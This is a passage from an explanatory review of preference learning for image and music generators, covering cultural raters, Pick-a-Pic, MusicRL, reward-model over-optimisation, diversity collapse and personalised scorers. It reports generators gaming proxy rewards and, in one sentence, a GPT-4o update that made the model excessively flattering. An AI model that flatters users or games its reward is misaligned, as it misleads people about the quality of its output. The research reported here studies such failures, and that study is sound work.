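Six months later, the representative of the Kenyan vision organisation, who had spent months defining good representation, rated some of the images again. The two rounds agreed only moderately, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.54, compared with 0.24 between the scorer and the representative on the test images. Most changes were by a single step. Several ratings fell because the representative noticed something new, such as a blindfold or an implausible use of a cane. The researchers attribute the changes to growing skill rather than random noise, which is plausible but rests on a handful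 of examples.

Having one rater per community makes sense if that person has earned the authority to speak for the others, but it means the data contain no disagreement between members. A blind student who disliked the organisation's preference for classroom scenes would have had to say so during the consultation, because the ratings would not show it. The researchers also removed the most offensive images beforehand to spare the representatives, so the scorers may be unreliable on such images.

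### Cultural artefacts and unclear names

Sometimes people can judge a picture's accuracy only if they know what it depicts. In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested image generators on 300 foods, garments, buildings, celebrations and other cultural artefacts from 64 countries. For each country, they hired three people who held its nationality and identified with its culture. These raters scored how likely they were to find the pictured thing in their country, how closely the image resembled four real photographs, and how likely it was to show the named artefact.

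One example is banku, a Ghanaian dumpling. When the prompt was only the name, the system drew a bank, and adding "Ghana" produced a man. Adding "dumpling" produced a dumpling, but a Ghanaian rater pointed out that it looked generic. An outsider might have accepted that last picture.

General preferences again predicted cultural raters' judgments poorly. In a public arena where visitors choose between images from two systems, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would be expected to beat the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 93% of contests, based on their scores. When the cultural raters scored whether they would find the thing shown in their country, the newer system averaged 2.99 out of 5 and the older one 2.72. The results probably differ only partly because the judges were different. Arena visitors choose the picture they prefer, usually from images made with long, detailed prompts, while the cultural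 raters judged the cultural accuracy of images made with very short ones.

Some short prompts have more than one correct answer. "Damper" is both an Australian bread and a device that suppresses vibrations. If a system drew the device, an Australian baker and an engineer could give it opposite scores while agreeing about how both things look. Rege and colleagues removed such ambiguous names because one of their automatic scorers cannot determine which meaning is intended. This makes CuRe a cleaner test of cultural knowledge but excludes cases in which the prompt itself causes people to disagree. With only three raters per country, the study was also not designed to measure how much people from one culture differ.

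### How much taste people share

Psychologists can study taste without this complication by showing people images with no prompt. They treat each rating as the sum of a part that everyone shares, a stable part that differs between people, and noise. They can separate the three by having people rate the same images twice. Suppose the shared part accounts for 40% of the variation in ratings, individual taste for another 40%, and noise for 20%. Two different people's ratings will then correlate at 0.4, and the same person's two sets of ratings at 0.8. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.5, so half of stable taste is shared.

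Hönekopp (2006) found roughly this for the attractiveness of faces in *Once More: Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?*. In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture*, Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) found more agreement about faces and landscapes than about architecture and works of art. If this carries over to generated images, a single score should work better for a prompt like "mountain lake at dawn" than for "abstract painting", even when everyone agrees on what the prompt means.

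For music, one group's judgements don't predict another's well. In *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) took a model trained to predict 158 people's ratings and tested it on other people's choices between generated clips. The model's most accurate score picked the clip that listeners considered more musical 62.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its score for how complex the production sounded did slightly worse than guessing. The two groups had answered different questions, and the model adds errors, so the result doesn't directly measure disagreement between the people. The 158 raters had also qualified by matching reference answers, which probably made them more alike than ordinary listeners.

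### Whether the judges wrote the prompts

The raters discussed so far judged images they had not asked for. The best-known exception is Pick-a-Pic, a dataset that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected through a free web application. Users typed a prompt, saw two images and chose one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image, and the user chose again. By the time of publication, 6,394 people had made 968,965 choices for 66,798 prompts, an average of about 150 choices per person. These users came mostly through social media, so they are volunteers interested in image generation rather than a sample of the public.

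Kirstain and colleagues kept an anonymous identifier for each user, which lets other researchers group the choices by person. Without identifiers, researchers couldn't tell whether a hundred choices came from one person or from a hundred people. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses data from the 631 most active users to study individual preferences.

Other large datasets rely more on people who did not write the prompts. ImageReward (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used hired annotators to compare images. The Human Preference Dataset series, on which the HPS scorers are based, began with choices that Discord users made among images from their own prompts, but its second version also used hired annotators. That version has about 798,000 choices for 434,000 pairs of images, according to *FestDPO* (2026), or fewer than two per pair on average. Such data can show what people tend to prefer across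 many prompts, but one or two votes on a pair cannot show whether people are split 60/40 or nearly unanimous.

To test how much it matters who wrote the prompt, Kirstain and colleagues asked friends and colleagues to predict which image the original user had chosen. A prediction earned half a point if either it or the user's choice, but not both, was a tie. These outsiders scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing, which is only 0.26 after the same correction for chance as before. PickScore, a scoring model trained on Pick-a-Pic choices for other prompts, possibly including some by the same users, scored 70.5%. Kirstain and colleagues call this "superhuman", but with 500 test examples the difference is too small to be confident that PickScore did better. They also stress that the outsiders knew nothing of the user's context, idea or motivation.

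Missing information about what the user meant explains only part of the shortfall. Users may also have had unusual tastes, or chosen almost at random between two similar images. A fairer comparison would need users to repeat their choices, to show how predictable those choices were.

Outsiders can say which picture they like, but they don't know what the prompt's writer meant, so asking more of them doesn't help. The writer's own choice is also incomplete evidence. Someone who typed "a wedding" and wanted a registry office, but was offered only a church and a red sari, might pick the church because the light was better. The dataset would then record a preference for church weddings. A study would have to ask writers what they had in mind before showing them any pictures to detect this, and Pick-a-Pic recorded only the prompt and the choice.

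## Experiments that train on many people's pooled feedback

Kirstain and colleagues collected choices from people who had typed the prompts themselves. Cideron and colleagues at Google DeepMind did the same for music, then used the choices to retrain the generator. They describe the result, MusicRL, as the first music generator to learn from human feedback. MusicRL is a useful test of pooled feedback because users knew what they meant by their prompts, while the reward model received only the words and the clip.

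### How MusicRL learned from its users

MusicRL started from MusicLM, an earlier Google model that generates music from a text description. MusicLM produces sound as a sequence of short codes, much as a language model produces words. Google made it available to the public on its AI Test Kitchen website. For each prompt, the site generated two 20-second clips, and the user could give a trophy to one of them or skip the choice. Users got no instructions about what deserved a trophy, because Cideron and colleagues wanted to learn people's overall taste. They kept only choices by users who had played both clips, which left 300,000 comparisons.

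They trained a reward model on 285,000 of these with the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model trained from scratch predicted users' choices no better than chance, so they started from a copy of MusicLM, which had already learned much about the structure of music.

They also used two automatic scores. They measured text match with MuLan, a model that represents music and descriptions in a common space, where a clip should lie close to the words that describe it. They measured sound quality with a model they trained to predict ratings from people who had judged only the recording, not how good the music was. Training MusicLM with these scores and the users' reward model produced three new versions. Selected raters compared them by listening to pairs of clips for 101 prompts and scoring each clip from 1 to 5.

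| Version | Trained to raise | Average rating | Decided comparisons won against MusicLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | – | 3.07 | – |
| MusicRL-R | Text match and sound quality | 3.54 | 83% |
| MusicRL-U | Score from the users' reward model | 3.54 | 74% |
| MusicRL-RU | Text match and sound quality, then the users' score | 3.82 | 87% |

The percentages for "decided" comparisons leave out ties. MusicRL-R won 65% of its comparisons with MusicLM, tied 22% and lost 13%, so counting a tie as half a win would reduce its 83% to 76%. All three versions clearly improve on MusicLM. Training with the two automatic scores, which used no feedback from users, worked about as well as training with 300,000 trophies. But the trophies added something the automatic scores lacked, because MusicRL-RU beat MusicRL-R in 66% of decided comparisons.

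### What the trophies taught

The reward model picked the user's favourite in 60% of the 15,000 comparisons that Cideron and colleagues held back for testing. Members of their team listened to 156 pairs from the user data and also matched the users' choices 60% of the time. Cideron and colleagues cite an estimate of 73–77% agreement in an earlier OpenAI project on text summaries, and conclude that musical preference is unusually subjective. That is plausible, but with only 156 pairs, the team's true rate could be between about 52% and 68%.

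A reward model that predicts choices as well as a person does may still have more to learn. The two patterns of disagreement described earlier both produce 60% agreement, but they set different limits on a model's accuracy. If listeners split 72/28 on every pair, a model that always named the more popular clip would be right 72% of the time, so the reward model would be well short of the limit. If they agreed on one pair in five and split evenly on the rest, no model could exceed 60% without knowing who was choosing. The data can't distinguish these cases, because each pair has a choice from only one user.

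Cideron and colleagues ran several tests to find out what the reward model had learned.

| Method of predicting the user's choice | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Reward model with the prompt and the whole clip | 60% |
| Reward model without the prompt | About the same |
| Reward model with only 3–5 seconds of audio | 56% |
| Pick the clip with better sound quality | 53.3% |
| Pick the clip with the better text match | 51.6% |

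Removing the prompt made almost no difference, and users preferred the clip that was closer to the text barely more often than chance. Sound quality explains part of what they liked. Training with the reward model raised the sound-quality score from 3.5 to 4 out of 5, although that score wasn't used in training. A few seconds of audio accounted for six of the ten percentage points by which the reward model beat guessing. The other four seem to depend on how the music develops over a longer stretch.

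These results suggest that the reward model learned which clips people generally find appealing, and little about what a particular prompt meant. They are weaker evidence about the users, who may have cared a good deal about meaning but could choose only between two clips that the same model made from the same prompt. If both clips were techno-pop, a user who had meant guitar had no way to say so and could only give the trophy to the better techno-pop clip.

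When the clips did differ in style, MuLan's scores could have failed to reflect it. A guitar solo and a techno-pop beat both fit "upbeat workout music", so a measure of literal text match might score them equally even if the user chose entirely by which was closer to what they meant. The reward model would also have had trouble telling which clip the user meant, because its input doesn't identify the user. So some of the 40% of choices it failed to predict may have been consistent with what the users meant.

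Removing the prompt is also a limited test, because the audio still contains much of the prompt's information. A clip of bagpipes, for example, usually comes from a prompt that mentions bagpipes. A stronger test would ask users what they had in mind and then offer them clips that represent different interpretations of the prompt.

### The people who chose and the people who judged

Cideron and colleagues give several reasons to prefer feedback from users to feedback from paid raters. Raters often live in different countries from the users and may have different musical tastes. They listen for money, while users listen because they want to hear the music. Raters also need instructions, which can bias their answers. Yet the figures of 83%, 74% and 87% come from raters. Cideron and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that future work measure improvement from the users' point of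 view.

The raters were fluent in English and had more than six years' experience of listening to varied styles of music. They were asked to consider text match, sound quality and overall appeal. MusicRL-R was trained to improve the first two, so the evaluation probably favoured it over MusicRL-U. The users might have preferred MusicRL-U by a wider margin than the raters did, or disliked something that experienced listeners enjoyed.

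The raters also hadn't written the prompts, which the team had collected. Many were quite specific, such as "A modern, romantic slow waltz played by a jazz trio", which leaves much less open to interpretation than "upbeat workout music". The evaluation is good evidence that MusicRL makes better music from a clear description, but it provides very little evidence about whether MusicRL makes what people intended when the description is vague.

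### Reward models for images

PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic, is the closest image counterpart to MusicRL's reward model, since it also learned from users who chose between outputs for their own prompts. More recent image reward models rely mainly on annotators, and their developers put considerable effort into getting those annotators to agree. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.17 million comparisons of images, including photographs and the output of 16 generators. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, except for pairs from the image generator Midjourney, for which the researchers used the choices of Midjourney's own users.

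Annotators qualified by giving the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, drawn from 600 that 20 professional artists had judged. Ma and colleagues then trained only on pairs where they had more than 95% confidence in the annotators' verdict. Average agreement was 76.5%, up from 59.9% in the previous version of the dataset.

This filter makes sense if disagreement is mostly carelessness, but it also removes the pairs on which careful people differ because they understood the prompt differently or have different tastes. If 60 annotators in 100 took "workout music" to mean techno-pop and 40 took it to mean guitar, no pair with one clip of each would pass. The reward model would learn nothing about either reading from those judgements and would have to score such clips using what it learned from other data. HPSv3 gives each image a range of possible scores, much as distributional preference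 learning does, but the filter leaves few examples of real disagreement from which to learn that range. The qualifying test also gives the 20 artists considerable influence over whose judgement counts.

### Training an image generator directly

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies direct preference optimisation to image generators and so needs no separate reward model. A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise that developers have added to an image. For each image in a comparison, Diffusion-DPO takes the model's prediction error and subtracts the error of a frozen copy of the original model. Call this difference Δ<sub>w</sub> for the image that the person chose and Δ<sub>l</sub> for the one they rejected. The loss is

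$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)}}$$

The loss falls when the model improves more on the chosen image than on the rejected one, relative to the frozen copy. As before, a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. The formula has no term for the person who chose, so this method pools feedback just as an ordinary reward model does.

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of this kind using 851,293 choices from Pick-a-Pic. Diffusion-DPO improved the older generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 73% of test prompts according to PickScore, and on 61% according to CLIP, which measures how well image and text match. The paper's own method, DMPO, improved it on 82% according to PickScore and 66% according to CLIP. Text match improved here but declined slightly for MusicRL-U, perhaps because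 paired images differed more than paired music clips in how well they followed the prompt.

Two details make the gains less impressive. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset, without the comparisons, did about as well as Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, though not on the larger SDXL. PickScore is also not an independent measure, because it was trained on Pick-a-Pic too. But in a separate study by Li and colleagues, human judges preferred DMPO's images to those of the other methods.

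### When a higher score means a worse result

Training MusicRL-U raised the average score from its reward model from −1.5 to more than 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a three-point gap means the new clips should win about 95% of comparisons with the old ones, but raters preferred them in 74%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the raters weren't the users and the highest scores may have come later in training than the version the raters heard. Still, a predicted improvement larger than the one people notice is a common sign of over-optimisation.

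The problem is clearer in text match, which fell only from 0.58 to 0.55 at first but dropped sharply when Cideron and colleagues kept training on the users' score. One would expect this drop if the reward model hardly uses the prompt. A clip could then score well without being what the user asked for, and little except the penalty for moving away from the original model would keep the music on topic. The team trained for 5,000 steps but chose the version from step 2,000 after checking the scores and listening to the music.

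Training on other scores can go wrong in a similar way. After 10,000 steps of training on sound quality alone, the music's scores from the users' reward model began to fall. A score can also favour one reading of a prompt over another. Zhang and colleagues found that the music scorer trained on 158 people's ratings tends to give higher marks for complexity of production to rhythmic and electronic music, with tags such as "punchy kick" and "synth". Training a generator to raise that score would probably push its output for "upbeat workout music" towards techno-pop.

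*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) separates over-optimisation in image models into semantic collapse, where the content becomes unrecognisable, and diversity collapse, where the outputs become too similar. Neither necessarily lowers the score. In one experiment, users ranked images optimised for HPSv3 below the originals. Text models have a similar problem. In 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

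### Scores that prefer the typical image

Researchers often check for semantic collapse by scoring images with PickScore, ImageReward or HPSv2. This works only if the scores reflect whether an image follows its prompt. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested this by pairing a correct image of something unusual with an incorrect image of something familiar.

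In one example, the prompt describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The image that follows the prompt shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. The benchmark contains 45,400 such image pairs, covering animals, objects and people. For people, "typical" means fitting common stereotypes that link religion, nationality or sexual orientation with traits such as wealth or intellect. Other AI models checked that each image matched its own detailed description, and the two sets of images were almost equal in visual quality.

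The table shows how often each judge preferred the correct image on a sample of 900 pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human annotators | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |

PickScore and HPSv2 did worse than guessing, so something about the incorrect images raised their scores. A model that can't count branches would have little except the animal to distinguish the images, so the result doesn't show that either model detected the error and gave typicality more weight. Both models also learned to predict which picture people prefer, and many people would rather look at a cat than a cockroach. The human annotators instead judged which picture better matched the prompt.

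But developers use these scores as rewards, and such distinctions don't help a generator trained on them. The prompt specified only "an animal", so a cockroach is a legitimate reading. Training the generator to raise PickScore would probably make it draw cats more often, even when that meant losing a detail the user had specified. For "a wedding", the same tendency would favour whichever kind of wedding was most common in the training data. Roy and colleagues tested only the scores, so how strongly the bias carries over to a trained generator has not yet been measured.

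Roy and colleagues also trained a new scorer, ProtoScore, on 12,000 of their own examples. It chose the correct image in 91% to 98% of cases, more often than the human majority did, but its chance-corrected agreement with people was only about 0.2. This measure can be low even when two raters usually agree. For animals, the figures imply that ProtoScore and the annotators made the same choice about 89% of the time, but chance alone would produce 87% because both nearly always chose the correct image. The low chance-corrected agreement still suggests that ProtoScore can't identify the cases where people disagreed with the benchmark. They present it as a first step and warn that it may depend on the kind of examples it learned from.

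### Measured losses of variety

The earlier calculations predict that preference training will reduce variety by enlarging small majorities. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the image generator FLUX.1-dev changes when developers train it to raise its score on HPS-v2.1, a predecessor of HPSv3. They wrote 3,200 prompts asking for specific kinds of faces, artistic styles, layouts and lighting, and measured how much of the requested range the images covered. Higher is better in every column.

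| Version of FLUX | HPS-v2.1 score | Text match (CLIP) | Correct objects (GenEval) | Range of artistic styles | Range of lighting and tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | 0.315 | 0.663 | 0.179 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.293 | 0.522 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.283 | 0.517 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, with CLIP as a second reward | 0.343 | 0.317 | 0.636 | 0.133 | 0.316 |
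| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.323 | 0.636 | 0.253 | 0.412 |

DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO are standard reinforcement learning methods for image generators. Both raised their target score, but the images matched their prompts less closely and became less varied. The model trained with Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of its range of artistic styles. It also produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and failed to produce "black and white" images when asked.

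This is more serious than losing variety on vague prompts. If "a wedding" always produces a church, a user can still add "registry office" and may get one. But the prompts in this test already included that kind of detail, and the generator ignored some of it. Over-optimisation can therefore make a default hard to override, even for users who say exactly what they want.

The cause also seems different from the one in the earlier calculations, where training amplifies a majority among listeners. Chen and colleagues blame the reward model's quirks. HPS-v2.1 gives higher scores to smooth, glossy images, and in one example it gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered picture that people scored low, though the prompt asked for minimalism. So a generator can converge on a style that few people asked for, as well as on one that most people like. The experiment didn't record which reading each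 judge had in mind, so it can't show how much of the lost variety was minority readings.

A small simulation by Li and colleagues comes closer to that question. It used points on a plane instead of images, with 60% of the preferred points drawn from one cluster and 40% from another. Diffusion-DPO spread its output across both clusters and the space between them, but DMPO concentrated on the larger one. The difference comes from how each method measures the distance between the model and its target. Diffusion-DPO mainly penalises the model for missing outputs the target includes, while DMPO mainly penalises it for producing outputs the target excludes.

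Li and colleagues consider DMPO's behaviour more accurate, which is reasonable if the smaller cluster represents slightly worse pictures. But if the clusters represent techno-pop and guitar, the same behaviour drops the meaning that 40% of listeners intended. Scores and human judgements of individual images would probably not reveal this, because every image from the larger cluster can be excellent.

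Models can produce similar outputs for reasons other than preference training. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) shows that SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 [schnell] each produce little variation when given the same prompt repeatedly. To know how much variety preference training removed, a developer therefore needs measurements from before and after it, as Chen and colleagues provide.

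### Remedies during training

The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Chen and colleagues report that this penalty slows training and that developers have to tune its weight by trial and error. Stopping training early, as Cideron and colleagues did, takes less computation, but someone has to watch a second measure or listen to the output to know when to stop.

Another remedy is to add a second reward. MusicRL-RU, which was trained on text match and sound quality before the users' score, got the best ratings. Cideron and colleagues found that training on all three scores at once worked less well, possibly because the users' score was over-optimised in under 2,000 steps, while the others needed about 10,000 steps of training. In the experiments on FLUX, adding CLIP as a reward restored most of Flow-GRPO's accuracy and some of its variety. With DanceGRPO the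 results were mixed, and the range of artistic styles fell further, from 0.130 to 0.108.

Chen and colleagues designed D²-Align to correct the reward model's bias. They noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered HPS-v2.1's score for glossy images, which brought the score closer to human judgement. D²-Align learns a small adjustment to how the reward model represents every prompt, rather than searching for the right word to add. It keeps the generator fixed while learning an adjustment that gives the generator's existing images high scores, then trains the generator on the adjusted score.

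The resulting model produced more varied images than the original and matched the text better. Its HPS-v2.1 score rose less than with Flow-GRPO, as intended. The method requires an extra stage of training, with about 2,000 steps before the adjustment works well, and slightly lowers the GenEval score compared with the original model. Chen and colleagues also designed the variety test on which their method does best, so an independent test would be valuable. The method corrects a bias that applies to every prompt, such as a preference for glossy images, but it can't detect that a particular user wanted a registry office.

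### Remedies during generation

Developers can also increase variety when a user asks for images, without retraining the model. Because a diffusion model starts from random noise, different noise should give a different picture. Harrington and colleagues adjust the starting noise until the pictures for a prompt look different from one another, and report that this keeps the quality of the original model. *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025) also adjusts the starting noise, and reports a better combination of PickScore and variety than competing methods. Both approaches require extra computation for each set of images.

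A third method combines variety with a minimum score. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, by Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026), starts from systems that develop several candidate images at once and repeatedly replace low-scoring candidates with copies of high-scoring ones. The researchers prove that as the weight on the score grows, every candidate becomes a copy of the best one at that step. This is the same problem as preference collapse, but it can happen within a single request.

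Adding a bonus for variety doesn't fully solve the problem, because enough variety in a set can make up for an image with a very low score. Zhai and colleagues instead require every image to reach a minimum score and the set as a whole to reach a minimum level of variety. Above the minimum, a higher score brings little further benefit. A system could generate sets at random until one met both conditions, but this would be slow. If half of all images reach the minimum score, all four images in a set will do so only once in sixteen attempts on average, and some of those sets may still lack variety.

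The SatisDive method therefore adjusts the images while they are forming. It raises the scores of weak candidates and makes the stronger ones differ more from each other. If a candidate still looks unpromising late in the process, SatisDive replaces it with a copy of a better one, then makes the copy diverge from the original. At equal levels of variety, the worst image in each SatisDive set scored up to 0.43 higher than with ordinary steering on the generator FLUX (using HPSv3) and up to 0.70 higher on SANA (using ImageReward). For a prompt about two colliding viruses, ordinary steering produced four nearly identical pictures, while SatisDive produced four distinct ones that all met the minimum score.

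Zhai and colleagues show that raising the minimum score reduces how varied a set of images the system can offer, because fewer images qualify. The reward model determines which images are excluded. If it scores typical pictures higher, as PickScore does in tests by Roy and colleagues, a picture of a registry-office wedding might fail to qualify even though it is what the user meant.

The measures of variety also assess appearance, which is what matters in Zhai and colleagues' example of a user choosing the lighting, background and composition for a poster. But four images of church weddings, photographed from different angles and in different light, could count as a varied set even though none would suit a user who meant a registry office.

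## Experiments that learn one person's preferences

A user who has chosen registry-office pictures several times will probably want another when she next types "a wedding". Unlike a pooled reward model, a personalised system can use that history. It may store what it learns as a row of unlabelled numbers or as a list of art styles she likes. The format affects how much work she has to do, how well the system serves new users, and whether anyone can check what it has stored.

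### What the system stores about a user

The most direct approach is to learn a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for each user. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, do this in a model called PAMELA, which predicts how a person would rate an image:

$$\text{predicted rating} = h(\text{image},\ \text{prompt},\ \text{image description},\ d_u,\ v_u)$$

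Here *d<sub>u</sub>* encodes facts about user *u*, such as age and gender, and *v<sub>u</sub>* is the user's vector. Training adjusts the vectors and the network *h* together to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. No one assigns meanings to the numbers in these vectors beforehand. If someone keeps rating dark images higher than the model would predict from the other inputs, training changes that person's vector to raise the predicted ratings for dark images.

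A new user has no vector, so PAMELA borrows one. The user rates about 15 images, and the system represents each image by numbers that are similar for similar images. It averages these, giving more weight to higher-rated images, and finds the five training users with the most similar averages. The new user's vector is a mixture of theirs:

$$\hat v_u = \sum_{n=1}^{5} a_n v_n, \qquad a_n \propto \exp(\text{similarity}_n / 0.1)$$

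A training user with a similarity of 0.9 therefore counts about 2.7 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.8.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, instead describe everyone as a mixture of a few typical users, which the system also learns from the data. In one version, each typical user *k* has an ideal output *p<sub>k</sub>*. A real user has shares *m<sub>k</sub>* that add up to 1, and outputs score higher the closer they are to the user's own ideal:

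$$\text{score}(x) = -\lVert f(x) - f(a)\rVert^2, \qquad a = \sum_k m_k\, p_k$$

The function *f*, which is also learned, places outputs closer together when people find them more similar. Suppose workout clips lie on a line from pure guitar at 0 to pure techno-pop at 1, with a typical listener at each end. Someone with a 0.3 share of the guitar listener and a 0.7 share of the techno-pop listener has an ideal clip at 0.7. A clip at 0.9 scores −0.04 and a clip at 0.2 scores −0.25, so the system favours the first.

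PAL needs few choices from each person because it only has to learn their shares. But a mixture can only reach points between the typical users, so no set of shares describes a listener who wants a string quartet. PAL also assigns a listener who wants pure guitar on some days and pure techno-pop on others an ideal clip in between, which they may never want. In another version of PAL, the typical users' ideals depend on the prompt, so the same shares can lead to different styles for workout music and for a lullaby, but each user still has only one ideal per prompt.

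In *Personalize at Test Time*, everyone shares the same 50 dimensions, and only the weights are personal. An image's score for user *u* is

$$r_u = \sum_{j=1}^{50} w_{u,j}\, s_j$$

where *s<sub>j</sub>* is its score on dimension *j*. The dimensions come from a list of about 500 visual attributes, such as pastel colours or a melancholic mood. A model that reads both images and text marked which attributes appeared in 50,000 images, and a neural network compressed the marks into 50 numbers per image.

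The last approach stores words. Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues (2024), in *ViPer*, ask users to pick some images from a varied set of about 50 and write what they like or dislike about each. A language model turns the comments into lists of liked and disliked attributes. ViPer doesn't need a score, because it steers the generator by shifting the encoded prompt towards the likes and away from the dislikes:

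$$E(\text{prompt}) + \kappa\,\big(E(\text{likes}) - E(\text{dislikes})\big)$$

*E* turns text into numbers that the generator can use. The user sets κ with a slider that runs from 0, where the profile has no effect, to 1, where it has its full effect. ViPer makes a similar adjustment at each denoising step.

Users can read and correct a written profile, but anyone else who obtains it can read it too. One participant's published list of likes includes "Queer Art", which a stranger might take as evidence of that person's sexuality. A profile stored as numbers reveals less at first glance but isn't necessarily safer. *PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's internal representation of a user's choices could identify which of 300 users had made them. It identified the right user about 20 times as often as chance.

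### Fitting weights from five choices

Personal weights are the easiest of these to work out by hand. Suppose clips vary only in tempo and how electronic they sound, and a listener chooses between two clips five times. In two of the choices, the clips differ only in tempo, by one unit, and she picks the faster clip both times. In the other three, they differ only in how electronic they sound, also by one unit, and she picks the more electronic clip twice and the guitar clip once.

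The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each choice for any pair of weights. Fitting means finding the weights that maximise

$$\sum_{\text{choices}} \log P(\text{choice}) \;-\; 0.1\,\big(w_{\text{tempo}}^2 + w_{\text{electronic}}^2\big)$$

Without the penalty, the tempo weight would grow for ever, since a larger weight always makes two unanimous choices look more likely. With it, and with σ(*w*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*w*</sup>), the best weights satisfy

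$$1-\sigma(w_{\text{tempo}}) = 0.1\,w_{\text{tempo}}, \qquad 2-3\,\sigma(w_{\text{electronic}}) = 0.2\,w_{\text{electronic}}$$

| Dimension | Her choices | Fitted weight | Predicted chance that she picks the clip that is one unit higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo | Faster clip, 2 out of 2 | 1.63 | 84% |
| Electronic sound | More electronic clip, 2 out of 3 | 0.54 | 63% |

If one clip is a unit faster and another is a unit more electronic, their scores differ by 1.09, so the model predicts she will pick the faster clip 75% of the time.

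Five choices give little evidence of a person's preferences, so *Personalize at Test Time* starts from weights that fit all users and penalises each person's departure from them. If 60% of listeners prefer the more electronic clip, the shared weight is 0.405, and her weight becomes 0.63 instead of 0.54. A user with no history gets the shared weights. The majority's preference is therefore still the default, but a user can now move away from it by making different choices.

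Good predictions don't guarantee that the weights are right. The researchers tested the method on five invented users with known weights on five dimensions. After 100 choices from each, it predicted about 90% of further choices. Yet for one of these users, it estimated one weight as 0.44 instead of 0.22 and another as zero instead of 0.11. Such errors may matter little when the system ranks images like those it has seen, but they could matter more when it uses the weights to create new ones.

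### How well PAMELA predicts individual ratings

To train and test PAMELA, Maerten and colleagues generated 5,077 images with the recent systems FLUX.2 and Nano Banana. About 200 people rated them on a slider from "bad" to "excellent", considering how beautiful each image was and how much they liked it. Each image received 15 ratings, for a total of about 70,000, and the average person rated 365 images. Because so many people rated the same image, the data show where they disagree. But the raters hadn't written the prompts, so the ratings measure their taste and not whether an image was what they had in mind.

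The researchers kept 27 people out of training and tested how often each model correctly predicted which of two images one of these people had rated higher. They also tested the models against the average of everyone's ratings.

| Model | Individual ratings | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| HPSv3 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| ImageReward | 59.8% | 57.6% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 51.1% | 51.6% |

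PAMELA's lead over HPSv3, a general model that receives no information about the user, is only two percentage points for individuals. Even that probably overstates the benefit, because PAMELA's 66.3% accuracy is the best result on the test data among the 11 settings the paper reports for handling new users. Accuracy was 63.7% to 64.7% with 5 or 10 example ratings per person, about the same as HPSv3, and 64.7% to 65.1% with 20 or 25. More examples should not make it harder to predict someone's taste, so the peak at 15 may be partly luck.

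Another test suggests that the borrowed vectors reduced accuracy. Across PAMELA's images and two older collections of artworks and photographs, removing the user vectors raised accuracy for new users from 70.6% to 71.9%, but lowered it for people already in the training data from 73.1% to 71.2%. Part of the problem may be how PAMELA compares users, because a low rating still moves a person's average towards an image, though less than a high rating does. Two people who saw similar images can therefore look alike even if they disagreed about them.

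Demographic information added very little. Without it, accuracy for new users fell from 70.6% to 70.3%, and accuracy for known users rose slightly. This fits DIVE's finding that most disagreement is between people of the same gender, age and ethnicity. PAMELA can still tune images to a demographic group, and images tuned to younger users had more saturated colours. Younger users may prefer such colours on average, but tuning by age would give unsuitable images to a young user who prefers muted colours.

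The clearest test of personalisation used pairs of images that two people had ranked in opposite orders. A model that scores images the same way for everyone is right about one person and wrong about the other, so it can't do better than 50%. PAMELA was right 61.4% of the time for known users and 55.2% for new ones. It had learned something about individuals, but the known users had supplied an average of about 320 training ratings, which few people would do before using an image generator.

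Some of PAMELA's errors are on pairs that the person rated almost equally. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs with close ratings, its accuracy approached 80%. But HPSv3 improved almost as much, so near-ties don't explain why knowing the user helped so little.

### Whether people prefer images made for them

Maerten and colleagues tested whether PAMELA's predicted ratings could be used to produce images that people like better. They had a language model write 20 variations of a prompt, generated an image from each, kept the variation that PAMELA scored highest for a particular user, and repeated this up to five times. They did this for 18 prompts and six people from the training data, and also tuned images with two general scorers, HPSv3 and Q-Align. Participants then made 7,650 comparisons without knowing how any image had been produced.

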